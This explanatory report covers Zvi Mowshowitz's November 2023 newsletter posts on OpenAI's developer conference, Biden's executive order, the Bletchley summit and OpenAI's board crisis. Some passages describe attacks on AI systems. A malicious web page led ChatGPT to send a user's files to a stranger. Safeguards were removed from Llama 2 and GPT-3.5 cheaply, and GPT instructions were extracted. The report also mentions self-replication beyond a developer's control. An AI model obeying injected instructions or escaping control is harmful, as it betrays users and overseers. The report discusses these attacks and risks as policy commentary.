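# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI coverage in November 2023: the Bletchley summit and the OpenAI board crisis

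## How the newsletter worked, and its reading of OpenAI's developer conference

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence weekly. He also posts it on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. At the start of November 2023, President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI. That month, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held its first developer conference. On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within the week. Mowshowitz wrote about all of these events, usually within days and sometimes within hours.

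Mowshowitz came to AI from mathematics, trading and game design. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, calls him an "information hyperprocessor". His earlier essays dealt with how people stop using words to describe the world and start using them to signal loyalty, and with large organisations where managers rise by politics. He discusses these essays in Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023). During the pandemic he wrote regular posts on COVID-19, and in February 2023 he began a weekly AI roundup in much the same format.

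Mowshowitz is open about his views. He thinks AI may well kill everyone, and in mid-November he wrote that if anyone is allowed to train any model and AI abilities do not plateau, "The world ends." He is otherwise suspicious of regulation. In the same weeks he reviewed AB-331, a Californian bill on algorithmic discrimination, found its definition of AI broad enough to include an Excel spreadsheet, and called the bill "absurdly bad". He also asked opponents of regulation to help him with one piece of deregulation, an antitrust exemption for AI companies that agree among themselves to pause or take safety precautions. He told readers he would probably accept an offer from OpenAI of $10 million a year plus options to work on Superalignment, its programme for controlling AI smarter than people.

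### How a post is made

A typical entry starts with a quotation, often a whole Twitter thread or several paragraphs of a company's announcement. Mowshowitz comments directly underneath, in anything from a line to a page. He sorts the entries under headings that recur every week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects practical uses of present systems, and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" collects the failures. Later headings include "They Took Our Jobs", "The Quest for Sane Regulations" and "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". A subject too big for the roundup gets its own post. He was still using this system in 2026, when *AI #170* opened with the same two "Mundane Utility" headings. Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* puts his more recent output at five or more long posts a week.

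Mowshowitz puts the source next to his comment, so a reader can often check one against the other. But he works quickly and covers a great deal that he has had no time to examine, which he usually admits. At the start of November, for example, he recommended a three-hour interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that he had been too busy to listen to.

His main AI posts of the month were these:

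- 1 November: *On the Executive Order*, for which he spent Halloween reading the full text, and a follow-up collecting other people's reactions
- 2 November: *AI #36: In the Background*
- 7 November: *On the UK Summit*
- 9 November: *AI #37: Moving Too Fast*, and a separate post on OpenAI's conference
- 13 November: *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, on the reception of a podcast with the philosopher Nick Bostrom (LessWrong only)
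- 16 November: *AI #38: Let's Make a Deal*
- 20 November: *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*
- 22 November: *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*
- 23 November: *AI #39: The Week of OpenAI*
- 30 November: *OpenAI: Altman Returns* and *AI #40: A Vision from Vitalik*

### The roundups of 2, 9 and 16 November

The first of these roundups got its title from the subjects Mowshowitz had moved to other posts, which were the executive order, the summit and the debate on responsible scaling policies (developers' commitments to add safety measures as their models improve). He described what remained as "everything else". A week later he apologised for the length of *AI #37* and swore to raise his threshold for inclusion, but *AI #38*, published the day before OpenAI's board fired Altman, was even longer. One of its smaller items covered a report that the six-member board would decide when OpenAI had reached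 artificial general intelligence, at which point Microsoft's commercial rights would end. Mowshowitz commented that a company unable to keep such a system out of Microsoft's hands would be wrong to think it had one.

In all three issues, Mowshowitz held that the demand for fakes is mostly a demand for bad ones. When the *New York Times* reported that AI had muddied the war between Israel and Hamas by making people doubt real evidence, he answered in *AI #36* that people were spreading crude falsehoods because they wanted to, and that AI had little to do with it yet. Dominic Cummings, formerly chief adviser to the British prime minister, had forecast swarms of fake content. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #37* that realistic fakes would not overwhelm the ability to verify within a year, at least for anyone who cared to check. In *AI #38* he noted that terrorist groups were using image generators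 to slip altered pictures past automated filters, which again required volume more than realism. Mowshowitz's one-year forecast held up fairly well. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes at the end of 2024 and also concluded that political misinformation was mainly a problem of demand. Neither result is strong evidence about later years, when convincing video became cheap to make.

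He was much more alarmed about models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Participants in a hackathon at MIT had used a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose safeguards had been removed for about $200, and it explained how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Mowshowitz acknowledged in *AI #36* that an expert could work this out from published papers. But he argued that the model made it easy for many people to do what only a few could have done with effort, and that terrorist groups and cults had failed at biological weapons because they lacked the skill. His argument is reasonable, but the hackathon could not settle it because there was no comparison group using only a search engine. A reader on LessWrong asked how $200 could undo safeguards that had surely cost Meta far more to build. Mowshowitz answered that removing safeguards is a blunt task,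 while good safeguards must be detailed enough to avoid refusing harmless requests.

Mowshowitz was less alarmed about AI-designed poisons. In *AI #38* he dismissed most of a story in *The Verge* about an AI that had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. He argued that poisons are already easy to make and are hard to deliver to many people, whereas a virus or malicious software spreads by itself.

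The same issue reported that the European Union's AI Act was close to collapse. France and Germany, lobbied by their own start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had come out against any rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products are built on. Mowshowitz thought a law covering everything except those models would be the worst result, worse than no law at all. In December 2023 the negotiators instead agreed on a text with duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful, which is close to the tiered scheme he had defended.

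### What OpenAI announced on 6 November

Mowshowitz used this method extensively in covering the conference, reproducing most of OpenAI's announcement and answering it passage by passage. Commentators later listed the conference among the board's possible grievances against Altman.

The main product was GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of OpenAI's best model. Its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, held 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or more than 300 pages. Its knowledge ran to April 2023. Developers paid a third of GPT-4's price for input and half for output. Mowshowitz was pleased with all of this, and wrote that with this window OpenAI had retaken the lead from Claude 2, a model from its rival Anthropic.

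Within days, the developer Greg Kamradt tested how much of that window was usable. He hid a single statement at different depths in documents of different lengths and asked the model to find it. Recall began to decline above 73,000 tokens. It was weakest when the statement lay between 7% and 50% of the way in, but the model found a statement at the very beginning of a document of any length. Mowshowitz concluded that users should keep to shorter inputs but that a high limit did no harm. A week later, in *AI #38*, he quoted a test by Louis Knight-Webb that counted how many matches each model returned. GPT-4 did better below 27,000 tokens, with its best results around 16,000, but at 64,000 Claude 2 returned three times as many matches. Mowshowitz had announced in the previous issue, on 9 November, that GPT-4 had taken the lead, but he now advised Claude 2 for anyone filling most of a 100,000-token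 window.

Mowshowitz disagreed with a developer who had said that the new price of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, was competitive with rented versions of Llama. He said GPT-3.5 still cost five or six times as much, but by the prices printed beside the quotation it cost nearly seven times as much for input ($1 against $0.15 per million tokens) and ten times as much for output ($2 against $0.20). He also asked whether anyone could explain how OpenAI guarded against abuse of fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. He answered his own question in his next roundup, citing a paper he had missed in October which showed that ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to break GPT-3.5's safeguards. He concluded that offering fine-tuning at all should count as releasing the model without its safeguards.

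OpenAI also announced GPTs, a name Mowshowitz begged it to change. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose by giving it instructions, documents and a choice of tools. This takes no programming, and the user can share the result. Altman's example was a mentor that grills start-up founders on why they are not growing faster. Mowshowitz saw that a GPT was a configured chatbot, not an agent, which is a system that carries out a series of actions by itself. He found GPTs useful and harmless.

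The Assistants API was closer to an agent. It let developers build on a model that could run Python code in a sealed environment, search uploaded documents and issue requests for other programs to carry out. OpenAI's servers kept track of the conversation. One developer said he had removed two other companies' products from his code the same week. Mowshowitz thought it was good that OpenAI was wiping out start-ups this way, and he thought their founders should have planned for it.

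### His verdicts and what became of them

Mowshowitz agreed with Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, that the unglamorous improvements mattered most at first: faster answers, more recent knowledge, and one chat window for interpreting images, browsing the web and generating images. But he expected very large gains from GPTs later, once people had found the one to three that suited them, while Thompson expected most users to stay with the plain text box.

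Early results with GPTs were mixed. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, gave one more than 1,000 pages of rules for a complicated game. It guided him through the start well enough but invented a few rules and missed others without warning. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #38* that his own first attempt had failed, and he described GPTs as mostly a way to store and share good prompts. Users could also extract a GPT's contents with clever prompts, and one builder was already on the fifth version of his instructions to prevent this.

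OpenAI opened a store for GPTs in January 2024, but it never became the new App Store that some had predicted. Companies did adopt GPTs. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that about a fifth of its enterprise customers' messages went through a GPT or a project, a similar feature that keeps instructions and files together. That fits the modest description of 16 November better than the hopeful one of 9 November. Thompson seems to have been right about the general public.

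Mowshowitz was skeptical of the hype at the time. The developer McKay Wrigley had called the new tools "a 1000x improvement", adding that he had first typed 100x. "What of the sacred trust that is numbers?" Mowshowitz asked. He would accept one tenfold gain, loosely meaning a tool good enough to displace an existing product, and perhaps two, but not the three in a row that 1000x would require.

Mowshowitz was less careful with the copyright guarantee. OpenAI had promised to defend customers sued for infringement over what its models produced. He compared this to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was known for bets that could ruin him. He wrote that the guarantee was a great idea, except that it might destroy the entire company. But he thought it covered ChatGPT users in general, when it covered only developers and customers on the Enterprise plan.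 The guarantee may still have been a bad bet, but so far the expensive claims have been made directly against AI companies, mostly over training data. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion.

"Agents are where claims of utility go to die," he wrote, and he expected most of them to keep failing even if some began to work. Excitement over AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal, had already risen and faded that spring. His view was correct for the models of 2023 and roughly correct through 2024, but it no longer holds. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues warned against concluding from this that complex software had become cheap to build, but by late 2026 agents were often finishing programming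 jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mowshowitz had considered this possibility, writing that if agents did work far better than expected, it would not be especially good news for anyone hoping to stay alive.

Mowshowitz made a more durable point about agents in *AI #38*. Researchers had shown that instructions on a malicious web page could make ChatGPT send a user's private files to a stranger. He told readers to let a model read untrusted material or take actions that matter, but not both, because nobody knew how to fix the flaw. Developers later sold agents that do both. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

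He also predicted that when GPT-5 arrived, all this infrastructure would be waiting for it and would "suddenly get very interesting". GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. By then developers had mature ways to let a model run code, search files and call other programs, so the general idea was sound. But OpenAI had already built a replacement for the Assistants API, and nineteen days after GPT-5's launch it gave developers a year to move off the old API.

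## The executive order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Mowshowitz read all of its nearly 20,000 words and wrote in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all from one part of the government to another. Officials would study AI's effects on jobs, housing, health care and patents, and their reports would hint at which agencies might write rules later.

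Two provisions looked more solid to Mowshowitz. One eased visas for skilled AI workers, a change he wanted for every field. The other began work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and he hoped that even people who want AI to advance as fast as possible would support it. But he called the requirement that companies report very large training runs to the government "the biggest game in the whole document."

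### The reporting rule

The official text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Commerce Secretary to collect information from companies that were training, or planned to train, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the duty to report covered:

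- models trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP)
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- computing clusters in a single data centre with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the general threshold. Mowshowitz thought there was some chance that GPT-4 had crossed that threshold, but later estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of it. The biological threshold was far lower. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a model of that size trained mainly on DNA would have crossed it.

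The cluster threshold was also high. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, told Mowshowitz that it meant roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that nobody had publicly reported a cluster of that size. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

Before the order came out, Mowshowitz had argued for a threshold of about 10^26. He thought a lower one would have seemed unreasonable and provoked more resistance, and a higher one would have had too little effect. He acknowledged a real risk that 10^26 was too high, because he expected any model that crossed it and improved on its predecessors to pose "substantial existential risk". That expectation now looks too strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that the first released model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Nobody has shown that it posed that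 level of risk.

Mowshowitz was sorry that the executive order never mentioned existential risk. But he ended his quotation of the reporting rule shortly before a passage requiring companies to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. A model that copies itself beyond its developer's control is a standard example of the kind of disaster he fears, so the order addressed his concerns more than readers could tell from his post.

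Mowshowitz's main complaint was about the order's definition of AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. He asked whether this included an automatic toilet flusher, and whether it left out a system that set its own objectives. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and rated it above the government's. He expected the definition to be corrected, but the drafters had taken it from an existing statute, and President Trump's first AI order, in January 2025, used the same one. The definition probably did little harm to the reporting rule, which depended on the number of computing operations.

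He also disliked the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. "Seriously can we please stop doing that," he wrote, though he thought the rule itself eminently reasonable.

On LessWrong, one reader called the reporting threshold of 10^26 far too high. The reader argued that the rule only required companies to tell the government what they were doing, which was so small a burden that no one needed to be exempt. The reader added that many people thought a model of that size had a real chance of being catastrophically dangerous within three to five years, and that the public would side with the government if companies that admitted their technology could cause extinction complained about a form. Mowshowitz replied that a rule that immediately reached beyond the major laboratories would have drawn a very bad reaction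 and been hard to sell to the administration. He added that he might be wrong, and that the Commerce Department could change the number.

The reader suggested that very few companies trained models above 10^20 operations. This was a mistake, since a single A100, a standard AI chip of the time, could perform that many in about four days. But the argument works just as well for a threshold of 10^25. The European Union chose that threshold a month later and still kept its law.

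### Models or applications

Many of the responses in Mowshowitz's follow-up post, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, were furious, and he called some of them unhinged. But Andrew Ng and Jim Fan made a serious case against regulating models at all.

Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, wrote that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches more developers every year, including small companies with no compliance staff. He wanted the government to regulate applications instead. One advantage is that a regulator can check a medical device or a driverless car against what it is supposed to do, whereas a general model has no single purpose to test.

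Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, agreed that AI in medicine and driving should meet strict requirements and even pass audits. He also described a weapon that anyone could build with under 100 million parameters by combining an object detector, a classifier trained to recognise ethnicity, and a gun mounted on a robot dog. A rule based on the number of training operations would not cover the robot but would add paperwork for a harmless chatbot.

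Mowshowitz answered that a sufficiently capable model "implies its application". He argued that if its weights are public, somebody will use it for everything it can do, whatever the law permits. He also thought policing applications would be more intrusive, because someone would have to check the commands people gave to every general model, while enforcing a rule on training would only require monitoring a few very large data centres. He pointed out that most of the order already dealt with applications.

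The disagreement is about whether a general model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Fan's robot shows that small models can do terrible things, which is a good reason to have rules for weapons, but large models could still be unsafe without rules of their own. Mowshowitz's argument has little force for models that are merely useful, as he agreed the models of 2023 were.

American policy has since moved towards him. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing frontier models before release, and Senator Ted Cruz praised it for recognising the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, called the order a close call but "a reasonable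 compromise". In 2023 Ng had said that the right place to regulate was the application.

### Whether reporting rules only grow

Other critics accepted that the order required little but objected to what would follow. Nabeel Qureshi wrote that regulations usually start out reasonable and then tighten without ever loosening. Maxwell Tabarrok remarked sarcastically that no law asking bureaucrats for reports had ever turned into a huge waste of time. The usual example of a law that did is the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970. Like the order, it requires only reports, in which federal agencies describe a project's environmental effects before going ahead. By the late 2010s, the average full environmental impact statement ran to more than 600 pages and took four and a half years to complete.

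In his reactions post, Mowshowitz wrote that the rules might grow into an undue burden but that he did not expect it. One reader commented, "It's a guarantee." Another argued that opponents should fight the rules now, while they were still mild, just as people worried about AI want to act before the systems become dangerous. This is a good argument, and it is hard for Mowshowitz to reject because he reasons the same way about AI.

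Mowshowitz conceded that the slippery-slope argument was usually valid and was the correct reason to worry about the order. But he thought that people who made the same objection to every proposal told him nothing about this one, and that their only alternative was to do nothing indefinitely. If a large model was harmless, he said, its developer would only have to file a few lines.

Mowshowitz hoped that stricter rules would follow the executive order. One critic claimed that requiring companies to report how they protected their model weights amounted to a ban on open models. Mowshowitz replied that a developer could comply by reporting that it had posted the weights for anyone to download, but added that he would favour a ban on open models if the order led to one. He also wanted the government to eventually be able to stop dangerous training runs, so people who feared that power had no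 reason to be reassured by the order's mildness.

The same critic had equated 10^26 operations with 0.1 exaflops, which is too small by a factor of a billion. Mowshowitz repeated the figure without comment, and a reader pointed out the error.

### Antitrust

The order also directed agencies to promote competition in AI and stop unlawful collusion. Mowshowitz found the prospect of antitrust enforcement "rather horrifying" because it could block the safety agreements he wanted exempted. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The complaint doesn't establish that the companies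 broke the law, but Mowshowitz had identified a real obstacle almost three years earlier.

### Repeal, and the survival of 10^26

The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as the law firm Wiley recorded in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

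Mowshowitz had quoted the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who thought it better to give the administration's AI safety work little coverage because attention might make Republicans oppose it. A reader disagreed and expected the right to become more concerned about AI safety than the left, citing a poll in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk. Yglesias's concern was borne out in the next election, when the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. The 2026 order suggests that the reader was also partly right.

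The threshold outlived the order in state law:

- **California:** SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risks if their revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
- **New York:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
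- **Illinois:** A law signed in July 2026 adds yearly independent audits from 2028 and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe.
- **Connecticut:** The state's new protections for whistleblowers at AI companies use the same thresholds for operations and revenue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The European Union's threshold is 10^25, a tenth as high, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft bill also closely follows the state laws.

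The critics who expected the rules to grow were partly right. Companies that once would only have had to file reports with the government must now publish safety plans, and Illinois will require them to pay for audits. But the federal rule no longer exists, and the revenue test has so far exempted the small companies Ng was worried about.

Contrary to Ng, Mowshowitz thought the threshold might have to come down, because better algorithms would get more capability out of the same 10^26 operations. Nobody has changed it. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and recommends combining them with tests of what a model can do, which would reduce both problems.

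Another LessWrong reader made the best forecast of the order's legacy, and the state laws have since supported it. He argued that the order's vocabulary mattered more than its demands, because once an official document had defined "model weights" and measured computation in operations, later legislators could build on those terms without explaining them from scratch.

### What the governments agreed at Bletchley Park

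Mowshowitz had complained that the order's list of foreign partners left out China, apparently because nobody had called to ask. The British did ask, and *On the UK Summit* reported under the heading "Someone Picked Up the Phone" that the US Commerce Secretary and a Chinese vice minister both spoke about AI safety at the event.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models posed particular risks, from deliberate misuse and from problems of control, that could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They made non-binding promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, including better safety tests and more openness from developers.

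Mowshowitz would have preferred "existential" or "extinction" to the declaration's "catastrophic", but wrote that it "will have to do". He judged the text by what so many governments could plausibly sign, and said he would have been thrilled to hear of it six months earlier. He also noted that it let each country handle ordinary AI in its own way while promising closer cooperation on frontier models, which was the division he wanted.

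Mowshowitz could compare it with a stronger statement that Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, had just issued. They warned that AI might pose an existential risk within decades, and called for mandatory registration of models above a set level of capability, independent audits, and red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown. Mowshowitz called their statement "the real thing", though he did not know how much influence its Chinese signatories had.

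Mowshowitz was harder on the host, British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who had earlier named existential risk from AI as a priority but left it out of his closing speech. Mowshowitz presumed that Sunak wanted to keep everyone in agreement, but still found the omission "deeply disappointing". When a reporter asked when people should start losing sleep over the danger, Sunak said they should not, because experts disagreed about it, but that governments should act despite the uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed that governments should act, but said that disagreement among experts is no reason to sleep well.

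### The companies' safety policies

Before the summit, the British government published 42 recommended safety practices and asked the leading AI companies how they would carry them out. All the biggest companies replied, "even Meta". Mowshowitz considered the responses one of the few strongly substantive parts of the summit, because outsiders could now compare the companies and push them to improve.

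Mowshowitz ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI clearly second, though one source he trusted rated the two equally. He agreed with the order in a published set of grades, except that he thought they underrated OpenAI. A high rank was not necessarily praise, since "Reality does not grade on a curve." He would have thought Anthropic's policy quite good if the company had presented it as partly a promise of future work and had also campaigned for government rules. He thought the company's mixed messages on both points weakened the policy.

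### Success or theatre

The governments also agreed to meet again, in South Korea after six months and then in France. "Given that, I am willing to declare this a success," Mowshowitz wrote. No single meeting could have produced a treaty, so he cared most about whether the countries would keep talking. Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and attended the summit, also argued that regular summits would start a dialogue between governments, and that without global coordination there was no good future. Heim, who had co-organised a workshop three months earlier on what the summit should achieve, found that the summit had met most of those goals.

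Others saw little value in the summit. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, joined trade unions and others in a letter calling it a lost opportunity "dominated by big tech". The campaign group Control AI objected that neither the declaration nor Sunak's speech mentioned extinction. PauseAI, which wants to halt the training of more powerful models, welcomed the companies' agreement to let governments test models before release, but said governments would eventually have to step in before training. One LessWrong reader thought countries should instead have gone through the United Nations, where Russia and North Korea have seats.

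Mowshowitz agreed that the summit had clearly raised awareness, but warned that "raising awareness" often means not doing anything. Qiu had also remarked that the delegates hardly discussed agents. Mowshowitz called this an unfortunate oversight and wrote that there was no plausible world in which AI kept improving without agents becoming ubiquitous. He was right, though two days later he joked about how badly the agents of 2023 worked.

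### Three years later

Mowshowitz wrote that in five years people might see the summit as a watershed or as a day when nothing important happened, and that neither would surprise him.

The later summits have been disappointing. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies did promise to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within set limits. But France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these meetings have shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. Mowshowitz had called Bletchley a success because of the meetings that would follow, and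 given how those meetings went, his verdict looks generous.

The company policies lasted better. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring frontier developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and the state laws now require much of what the companies offered voluntarily in 2023. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point. His support is notable because the think tank usually favours free markets.

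Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the summit, has also survived, and was still testing leading models in 2026. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias or free speech. This narrower job still includes the weapons and hacking risks that the governments named at Bletchley.

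The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks. Mowshowitz joked that this would be "the opposite of news" if Bengio were not chairing it. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The United States declined to endorse the second report.

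## Why the board fired Altman: his account and the later evidence

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Microsoft and others had invested in a company it controlled, after being warned that the company had no obligation ever to make a profit. The nonprofit's directors had to put its mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, ahead of the investors. They answered to no shareholders, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive or choose new directors.

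By November the board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist and co-led Superalignment. The other three worked outside OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. Three other directors had left within the past year. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the developer Simon Willison highlighted a *New York Times* report that the board had been fighting for over a year, notably about who should replace the departed directors.

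### The weekend

Mowshowitz published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* on Monday 20 November, with the outcome still open. Its main events, in Eastern time, were these:

- **Thursday 16 November:** The board told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, what was coming. She was to be interim chief executive.
- **Friday 17 November:** At 3:28 pm the board fired Altman, having met by video without Brockman, whom it also removed as a director. Microsoft got one minute of warning. The announcement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".
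- **Saturday and Sunday:** The directors let two deadlines for their resignation pass. Altman visited the office on a guest badge, and Murati tried to rehire him. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.
- **Monday 20 November:** At 2:53 am Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. At 8:15 am Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Then 505 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Murati signed first and Sutskever twelfth.

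About 95% of the staff eventually signed. Overnight on 21–22 November, the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

Mowshowitz promised to stick to what he knew "for sure, or at least close to sure", and he mostly did. Many people suspected that a secret breakthrough had prompted the firing. He quoted the remark by Altman that had encouraged this suspicion and added that there was no concrete evidence for it. He also quoted Shear, who had checked the board's reasons before taking the job and said it had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

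But in the same list, Mowshowitz also stated as fact that the board felt Altman was moving too quickly and without enough concern for safety. A LessWrong reader who had seen basically nothing concrete asked for proof. The reader was right to ask, because this turned out to be the weakest item in the post.

Mowshowitz limited himself to two judgements. He thought the board had "massively botched" the removal whatever its reasons, because if it had good ones, it needed to share them. Nobody has seriously disputed this since, and Sutskever himself later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Mowshowitz also thought that everyone involved was doing their best under great stress, with very different information, and that none of them were villains.

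### The argument of 22 November

Two days later, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Mowshowitz tried to explain why the board had fired Altman. He warned that no outsider knew the directors' motives.

Mowshowitz started from the limits of a board's power. A board can hire or fire the chief executive and choose its own members, and everything else it does depends on the threat of using those powers. Because firing a chief executive is so disruptive, he can protect himself by making it more so. Mowshowitz thought Altman had spent years doing this by hiring people who were loyal to him and shared his wish to build and ship products quickly. He believed that Altman's goal, short of building safe AGI, was full personal control of OpenAI, and that Altman sincerely thought this was best for everyone.

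On the board, Altman could count on his own vote and Brockman's. Toner, D'Angelo and (Mowshowitz presumed) McCauley wanted a slower, more cautious company. Altman was confident that Sutskever, the remaining member, would support him.

In October, Toner had published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels on how outsiders can tell whether governments and AI companies mean what they say. One way is to look for costly signals, which are actions or promises that a government or company would lose a lot by faking or going back on. *Decoding Intentions* credited OpenAI with some of these signals and Anthropic with more, and described the release of ChatGPT as having set off a race. Mowshowitz thought this was plainly true, and called the paper "a trifle" because it was so obscure.

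The *New York Times* had just reported an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper, and that it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board.

Mowshowitz inferred that Altman was using the paper as a pretext to remove Toner from the board. With Sutskever, Altman had three votes out of six, a tie. Without Toner, he would have had three out of five, enough to appoint directors he liked. But Sutskever had changed sides, so for the moment the others had four votes. They could use them to fire Altman or watch him turn OpenAI into "a personal empire".

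Mowshowitz also listed other things that could have alarmed a board committed to the mission:

- Altman was seeking tens of billions of dollars from Saudi investors for a chip company, and was planning a separate AI hardware company.
- OpenAI had reportedly lobbied against real requirements for foundation models in the EU's AI Act.
- It had cut prices to grow faster, which made it more dependent on Microsoft.
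- It had offered customers the copyright guarantee and released new products at its developer conference, perhaps despite safety concerns.
- Several of its leading researchers had left to found Anthropic. If they were right to leave, Altman was not following OpenAI's charter, and if they were wrong, he had still created a rival.

Mowshowitz thought the board kept quiet because it had many small reasons to distrust Altman and no single decisive one, and people who hear ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest. Giving details could also have created legal trouble or made a settlement harder.

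Mowshowitz thought each side was prepared to destroy OpenAI rather than let the other control it. The staff letter had quoted the board as saying that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", which most people took as proof that the directors were unfit. Mowshowitz called the remark highly reasonable, because the mission might be better off without the company if the only alternative was for Altman to have full control and not take safety seriously enough.

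### What readers objected to

The *Times* had reported the paper, the email and the discussion of Toner's seat, but not that they caused the firing. One LessWrong reader said the newspaper had only implied this, and that Mowshowitz's post depended on its being true. Another admired the post except for its claim that "Altman started it", because nobody outside OpenAI, and perhaps few people inside, knew who had. Mowshowitz had said only that Altman's move "likely played a part", but he made it central to the rest of his account.

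Other readers questioned whether the board had only two choices, since the four directors who could fire Altman could instead have filled the empty seats with people willing to stand up to him. The reply on the thread was that this would also have been a vote of no confidence, and would have left an angry Altman in charge. That is a fair reason to expect a fight, but it is hard to see how it could have gone worse for the directors than firing him did.

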